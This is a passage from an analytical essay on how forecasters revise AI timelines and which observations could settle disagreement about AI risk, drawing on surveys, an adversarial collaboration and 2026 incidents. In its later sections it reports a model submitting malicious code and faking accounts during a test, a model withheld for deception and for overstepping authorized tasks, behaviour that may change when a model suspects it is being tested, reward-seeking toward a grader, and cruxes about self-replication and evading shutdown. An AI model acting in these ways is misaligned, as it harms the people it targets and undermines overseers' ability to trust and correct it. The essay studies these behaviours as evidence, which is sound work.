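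LEAP's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, which they thought 80 per cent likely. That is three years later than the 2047 date from the 2023 researcher survey, even though LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work and should be easier to meet. But the panel includes economists and policy staff as well as computer scientists, and LEAP counts AGI as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it exists, so the later date does not show a loss of confidence. LEAP's later surveys have turned to the risks and benefits of AI.

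### The people who wrote "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, have the longest public record of revisions. Both worked on *AI 2027* and now work at the AI Futures Project. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which each thought there was an even chance of AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* says only that both forecasts moved about a year and a half earlier.

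| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Lifland made his first large revision in direct response to results on the MATH benchmark. He had forecast those results for Steinhardt's contest, and in July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU. He has forgotten exactly why he moved his forecast to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI soon.

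Both men pushed their forecasts later during 2025. In February Kokotajlo went from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he accepted an argument that a gap would remain between passing benchmarks and doing real work. He suspected that events such as the pretraining slowdown had made him receptive to it. By November he thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and his estimate was "around 2030". Lifland moved to 2033 in July after correcting errors in their forecasting model and accounting for "downlift", presumably METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. By November he had moved to 2035 because of early results from a new model.

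Newspapers made these revisions look larger than they were. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian and other papers compared the forecasters' old most likely year with their new median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. The two can differ a lot. If someone gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028 and 10 to 2029, and spreads the other 55 over later decades, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is after 2029.

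In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. The length of coding tasks models could do was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the group had assumed, and coding agents had become much more useful and popular. Kokotajlo had also thought that AI would need to handle tasks that take a human three years before it could replace a company's programmers. He lowered that to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

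In August, AI Futures Project changed its forecasts little but was more confident in them. It had estimated when AI would replace programmers using three methods, based on the length of coding tasks AI could complete, how much AI sped up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for each method, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. AI Futures Project acknowledged that these people might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

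The same August update compared the scenario with events and found that they were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed. It admitted that China had not merged its AI projects and that the leading American laboratories were less secure than the scenario had assumed. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a poll. The update raised the possibility that a different measure would have been better, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be right, but it is the kind of explanation Lakatos described, in which a failed prediction is attributed to the measurement and the theory is kept.

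Their confidence lasted less than three months. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's estimate that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. They took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expected that during 2027 a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the best human researchers working without AI, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

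They used Bayes' rule directly for part of this revision. Their model produces many simulated futures, and they kept only those in which AI was already speeding up research as much as METR had estimated. Fewer than 40 out of 1,000 futures would have met that condition. In those futures, the median date for an AI that could replace the research staff was February 2027. This method is sound if the model is right, but a model may be wrong when 96 per cent of its futures don't match the estimate. They tried to find out what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion. They also checked their result against simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All of these dates still depend heavily on METR's estimate, which has a wide range.

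Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of such revisions but wrote that many people seemed to be "fixing their failure to update previously" rather than responding to news, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. He put the chance of a fully automated research staff in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent and worried that some people were now overreacting.

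### A proof expected in the 2040s

In November 2025, forecasters on a Metaculus question about the remaining Millennium Prize problems expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in December 2059. Their forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and it was 2035 just before Levent Alpöge announced his and Claude's proof on November 20, according to Mowshowitz. The forecast had moved closer but was still nine years too late.

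Part of that gap comes from people who made a forecast and never returned to update it. A crowd forecast is usually a median, the middle answer. Suppose 21 people have forecast 2050. Nine of them read the news and move to 2030, while twelve do not log in again. The median is the eleventh answer, so it stays at 2050, although everyone who updated now says 2030. If two of the twelve log in and also move to 2030, the median falls to 2030. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that active forecasters expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but much later than 2026.

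Few people answer such questions, which makes the problem of outdated forecasts worse. The 2059 date, for example, came from 21 forecasters. Outdated forecasts may also have affected Steinhardt's contest, where a reader asked whether Hypermind's poor second-year results included first-year forecasts that nobody had updated.

A median also doesn't show how much chance people gave to an early result. On a small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, 16 traders put the chance of a proof at 25 per cent. Those traders would be much less wrong than a date of 2035 suggests, although the market also required publication in a journal.

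The expert panel did better with a broader question. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), in August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AI did so within 15 months, so the forecast was on the right side of 50 per cent. But the question was easier than one about the Riemann hypothesis, because any unsolved Millennium problem would count, and so would substantial help.

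Outdated information does not explain all of the surprise. OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on October 6, each solving an open problem, but Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the Riemann proof six weeks later was still a huge surprise. Claude did no better than people. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. It later recognized that its biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

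### Good surprises and bad ones

A fair forecaster should revise a forecast as much after a disappointment as after an equally surprising success. To test whether forecasters do this, researchers would need the same people to state probabilities before both kinds of surprise and forecast again afterward. No group has yet run such a test on a useful scale, but some partial tests exist.

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines that could outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

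| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
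| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI's article reacts differently to the two kinds of error. It says that forecasters as a whole should not update much from having overestimated SWE-bench, and suggests that models may still fall short on some problems or that the result was chance. But it says that the revenue figure, which forecasters underestimated, may mean AI is an even bigger deal than people thought. The difference is partly fair, because a miss of seven points on SWE-bench is smaller than a miss of a factor of two on revenue. Still, the SWE-bench miss was not trivial. The best score when the survey closed was about 72 per cent, so forecasters expected a rise of 16 points and got nine. If beating the Cybench forecast by 20 points is a reason to expect faster progress, falling seven points short on SWE-bench is a smaller reason to expect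 slower progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are better examples of balance, at least recently. Over the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date about two and a half years later and Lifland about three and a half, and in April both moved earlier again. Some of the 2025 delay can be explained without bad news. If someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, with an even chance within ten, then after an uneventful year the even chance is still ten years away, and the date has moved a year later. Over nine months, this effect explains a delay of at most about nine months. Both men moved much further than that, so they were responding to evidence.

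Their earlier records look less balanced. Between 2021 and April 2025 Lifland moved his date earlier five times, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone the same way only one time in 16. By Bayes' rule, forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, so this run is a mild sign that he was updating too slowly. But it is only one person's record, and he would have been right to move his date quickly in those years anyway.

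Two other sources do not settle whether forecasters respond to disappointments as readily as to progress. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, progress was much faster than forecast on MATH and slightly slower on altered images. His review a year later covers only MATH and MMLU, so it does not show whether forecasters lowered their expectations for altered images as readily as they raised them for mathematics. In LEAP, more panelists raised their forecasts than lowered them between 2025 and 2026, but most of the news in those nine months was of progress, so the panel has not yet had to respond to a serious disappointment.

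People can also overreact to large surprises. In the week after the Riemann proof, a real-money market raised the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought the earlier 5 per cent had been too low.

A better test may come in 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and had argued publicly that AGI was decades away, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry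 at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. If the year ends without it, that will be the largest failure of a dated prediction in his career as a forecaster, and his next median will show how far he changes his forecast in response.

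## Which observations would separate positions on AI risk

If 2027 ends without superintelligence, Kokotajlo will have to revise his dates, but this will be little evidence about whether superintelligence would be safe. Its safety depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

### Why a setback leaves the gap open

The risk can be written as a product:

risk of catastrophe = chance of very capable systems × chance that they pursue harmful aims × chance that safeguards fail

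Each chance assumes that the conditions before it hold. Suppose a worried person gives the conditions on capability, aims and safeguards chances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 18 per cent. An unworried person gives 0.6, 0.02 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.12 per cent. These figures are invented, but real estimates differ by as much. The worried person's estimate is 150 times higher. Capability accounts for a factor of only 1.5, while aims account for a factor of 20 and safeguards for a factor of 5.

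If AI suffered a bad setback and both people cut their estimated chance of very capable systems by a third, their risk estimates would fall to 12 per cent and 0.08 per cent. Both would have good reason to worry less, but their estimates would still differ 150-fold. Even if a result made them agree completely about capability, their risk estimates would differ 100-fold.

The three chances are not independent. A delay gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI and governments more time to make rules, so a setback should also lower the chances of harmful aims and failed safeguards. This indirect effect could be larger than the direct one. If the delay also cuts the worried person's chance of harmful aims to 0.3 and of failed safeguards to 0.4, that person's estimate falls from 18 per cent to 7.2 per cent. The gap stays at 150-fold if the unworried person makes the same proportional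 cuts, and shrinks to 90-fold if the unworried person thinks the extra time changes neither chance. Better safeguards alone would narrow it to tenfold only if the worried person thought the extra time made safeguards 15 times less likely to fail.

Extra time also helps only if people use it to prepare. The researchers who met on Lake Como in 1972 had decades to do so but put off action. A long stall might reduce funding for safety research along with other AI research.

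Multiplying three guesses also makes the answer look more exact than it is. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, whereas uncertainty about a fair die comes from chance. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. Likewise, someone who can't choose between the two sets of figures above could put the risk anywhere from 0.12 to 18 per cent.

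### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would move one side towards the other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. Eleven were skeptical of the risk, including nine superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned, and many of them were safety researchers. Recruiters for the concerned group started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

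The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy for a million years. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31.

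The median estimate in the concerned group fell from 25 per cent to 20, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, which made them more hopeful about safeguards.

The skeptics and the concerned group made similar forecasts about capability. The skeptics gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group gave 88. Their forecasts of danger over a thousand years were also fairly close. The skeptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40. But the concerned group expected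 AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this in 2450. The groups therefore disagreed about when AI would gain power over the world, and a disappointing test score is weak evidence about that.

#### What a crux is worth

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all to be answered by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe they would give after a "yes". The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe each participant would give after a "no".

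They then calculated how much each person could expect to learn. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks it 35 per cent likely that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it can, her estimate will rise to 28 per cent, and if it can't, her estimate will fall to 15.7. The value of each answer is:

value = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

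Here q is Alice's old estimate, 0.2, p is her new one, and the logarithms are to base 10. A "yes" is worth about 0.0080 and a "no" about 0.0027. Weighting these values by how likely Alice thinks each answer is gives the question a value of 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question gives her about 2 per cent of the value of perfect knowledge, a high score by the study's standards.

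If AI caused two large disasters, the second worse than the first, the median skeptic's estimate of AI risk would rise thirteenfold to 1.3 per cent. But the skeptics put the chance of two such disasters by 2030 at about 0.25 per cent, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question, and it scored badly.

A second measure showed whether the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The best question by this measure asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Two versions of this question ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

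In the median pair, a skeptic (alias Blake) gave 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant (alias Yael) gave 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5 and barely change Blake's, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. A "no" would lower Yael's estimate to 19.4 and narrow the gap to 19.2. Blake thought a "yes" 15 per cent likely and Yael 31.5, which the researchers combined into 22.2 per cent. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they measured the reduction as 5.35 per cent on a logarithmic scale and then applied that percentage to the gap in points.

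By either figure, answering the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. Most of that narrowing would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if the dangerous abilities failed to appear.

#### The questions that scored highest

Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, the top question was whether three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the danger. For the median concerned participant, the answer would be 2.4 per cent as informative as perfect knowledge. A question about war between major powers came next at 2.0 per cent. For the skeptics, the top question was whether the median superforecaster would put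 the risk at 5 per cent or more. The answer would be 1.2 per cent as informative as perfect knowledge, and a question about progress in technologies able to kill everyone came next.

The median skeptic's view would not change at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds, so finding out whether they do would probably widen the gap between the groups. This table gives the groups' median answers to five of the questions. A row can combine answers from different people.

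| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, get resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable its own costly system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
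| Company investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | 10% / 25.8% | 0.05% / 0.11% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The study's question about investment comes closest to describing an AI winter. An investment collapse would lower the concerned group's risk estimate by about 60 per cent and the skeptics' by about 55 per cent, leaving a 200-fold gap between them, compared with about 230-fold without a collapse. The answers follow much the same pattern as the invented figures in the product, and the size of the fall suggests that both groups thought delay would help.

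The mathematics question has probably been settled. The Riemann hypothesis was on the question's list of problems, and the study asked for a panel to judge whether AI had supplied the key pieces of the solution. The skeptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had, so if anything it counts in favor of the skeptics' forecasting. Yudkowsky called the proof a warning, but the median concerned participant in 2023 expected to be slightly less worried after such a success.

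These medians come from 11 people in each group, and most answers took about ten minutes, so small differences may be chance. When the concerned group first considered the two escalating disasters, their median estimate after a "yes" was 37 per cent. After about an hour's thought on the same question, it was 17 per cent, lower than their starting point. People may also change their minds in ways they don't predict. Concerned participants expected most policy questions to change their views little, yet several had already become less worried because of policy.

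In 2025 *Risk Analysis* published an article from the project, described in Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The article's original subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the published subtitle refers to its limits. Such limits are common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had tried the method reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave complicated answers.

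### Ignorance, theory and causes

Skeptics of AI risk may not know the arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always turn off, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent likely to develop a drive to preserve itself. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent knew little or nothing of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

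Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and doubt could be the cause of unfamiliarity rather than the result, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The 2023 project is a better test. Its skeptics read the arguments, questioned specialists for hours and could summarize the case for concern well, but still put the risk near 0.1 per cent. Unfamiliarity may explain some doubt among AI researchers in general, but it doesn't explain why informed people still disagree so much.

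Rosenberg and colleagues found a deeper difference in what the groups counted as evidence. Skeptics thought catastrophe would require many things to go wrong in sequence and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group thought survival would require many things to go right. One reader replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary that if a long argument fails to persuade people chosen for their predictive record, that failure is strong evidence against it. This is a fair point, but the forecasters earned that record mostly on other subjects, and superforecasters did worse than experts on the first AI questions answered from the 2022 tournament.

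The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* examines the same dispute in podcast interviews. It uses language models to split each guest's argument into premises, then compares 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. About two-thirds of the disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, 19 per cent concerned present facts, and only 11 per cent concerned values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the models may have misinterpreted some speakers. Still, the result gives some hope that evidence could help, because people can test causal claims.

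The researchers also listed the most common arguments. Optimists most often argued that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and setbacks support that argument. Optimists also argued that machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans in its plans. A stalled benchmark doesn't help decide between those last two claims.

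### What people have said would move them

Yudkowsky has given few conditions for becoming less worried. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that people must align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because a failure would kill them. He also expected methods that work on weak systems to break on strong ones. If he is right, good behavior by today's models is almost as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one (a likelihood ratio near 1). His position could still be correct, but it discounts most of the reassuring evidence available beforehand. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at about 99 per cent, goes further. *Why They Disagree* records him comparing permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, a claim that no number of safe years could refute.

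Yudkowsky did accept a test on a narrower question. Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers in the 2023 study, expects AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky does, which would give people more warning. In an exchange from 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the likelihood ratio was at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. The result bears on danger only indirectly, in that abrupt progress would leave less time to repair safeguards.

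The median concerned participant in the 2023 project would have lowered their risk estimate from 25 per cent to 2 if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, and to 8 if somebody built a capable language model that provably never described violence. The proof would matter because it would show that people understood what goes on inside these models, not because it concerned violence.

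In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Clear superhuman performance at either would count against their view. They also argue that people can control AI without perfecting its aims, by monitoring it, limiting its access and using other methods that already protect risky systems. An AI that repeatedly defeated such controls in a well-run company would be the strongest evidence against their view, though they have not said how many failures would be enough.

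The dates in *AI 2027* have since moved in both directions. In a joint piece in *Asterisk*, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI-driven progress. They also agreed that strong AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to give up much of their framework. The disagreement between these two groups does depend on capability, and a long stall would favor Narayanan and Kapoor. But both sides allow for a few more years of unreliable AI, so the stall would have to last well into the 2030s.

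### Testing the evidence of 2026

#### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, the rate of attacks did not fall if they told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

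People who expect catastrophe can fairly say they predicted this. They have long argued that a machine could understand human values without acting on them, and the replay found such a gap. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also allows for it, since they had never relied on a model's good character. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and on their reading the remedy is to isolate such tests properly. The result is about equally likely under both positions, so it does little to separate them.

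A model faking accounts to wear down a stranger is strong evidence against the view that AI will remain a tool without aims of its own. People who held that view should not have expected this behaviour, even if the model was pursuing a goal its testers had given it. In Field's survey, 37 per cent of experts agreed with a statement of that kind.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which would support the optimists if training had fixed the problem. But the newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested, and a model that behaves well only when observed would produce the same result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion and checking whether the attacks return.

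#### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported more deception and difficulty keeping to authorized tasks.

In this event, a leading company trained a more deceptive model, which suggests that harmful aims are hard to avoid, but it also noticed the problem and gave up a release, which suggests that safeguards can work. A worried person might have thought it 70 per cent likely that a leading company would find such a fault in 2026, and 40 per cent likely that it would then hold the model back. An unworried person might have said 30 per cent and 90 per cent. The probability of the whole event is 28 per cent for the first person and 27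 per cent for the second, so its likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, even though they disagreed strongly about both parts.

The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on a similar moment, when a company finds signs that its best system is working against it and must choose between slowing down and racing on. Slowing down for one release is a weak test of that choice, because the commercial cost was modest and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case also does not clearly match the 2023 question about a developer disabling its own system, for which the groups' medians imply a ratio of 6 in favor of concern. OpenAI withheld a product, but the reports do not say that it tried to disable one. A better test would be whether the successor had stopped deceiving people or had become harder to catch.

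#### Siding with the grader

When an automatic grader scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, the model might learn to do what its users want or whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an experiment to distinguish the two. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded.

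This is the most informative alignment finding because the effect grew with the amount of training. Optimists who expect models to follow people's intentions better as they become more capable should have predicted the opposite trend, or none, so the likelihood ratio against them may well be 3 or more. The ratio is smaller against Narayanan and Kapoor, who can describe the result as an engineering fault that researchers can now measure, in a run that left out the usual remedy.

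The result also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's theory. His *AGI Ruin* argued that training a system on a measure does not make it pursue that measure, just as evolution did not make people consciously pursue the spread of their genes. An orderly drift toward the grader looks more predictable than his argument implies, and developers can redesign a grader. The finding therefore supports fears of reward-seeking machines more than it supports his theory. It comes from one run of one model, and the researchers had to implant the beliefs that distinguished the grader from the user. If the same drift appeared in models that had received full safety training, the ratio in favor of concern would be much larger.

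#### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's estimate that AI was greatly speeding up progress at Anthropic has already changed AI timelines. In 2023, nearly all the participants agreed that a sudden hundredfold gain in AI efficiency, or an AI that wrote and released better AI on its own initiative, would be a bad sign. METR's estimate meets neither condition, but it is evidence in the same direction.

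Evidence on the speed of AI development separates the positions well. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would accelerate its own development, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected bottlenecks, such as slow experiments, to hold it back. Even the most aggressive *AI 2027* model gave a speed-up as large as the one observed less than a 4 per cent chance. But if Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view implied a 1 per cent chance, the speed-up would still be about four times as likely under the *AI 2027* model.

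Fast progress raises estimates of danger, whereas a setback lowers them. In the opening example, suppose the worried person raises the chance of very capable systems from 0.9 to 1 and the unworried person raises it from 0.6 to 0.9. Their estimates of danger become 20 per cent and 0.18 per cent, still about 110-fold apart. Fast progress also leaves less time to prepare, unless AI speeds up work on control as much as everything else. METR would have to estimate the speed-up in safety research separately to show whether the time to prepare is shrinking.
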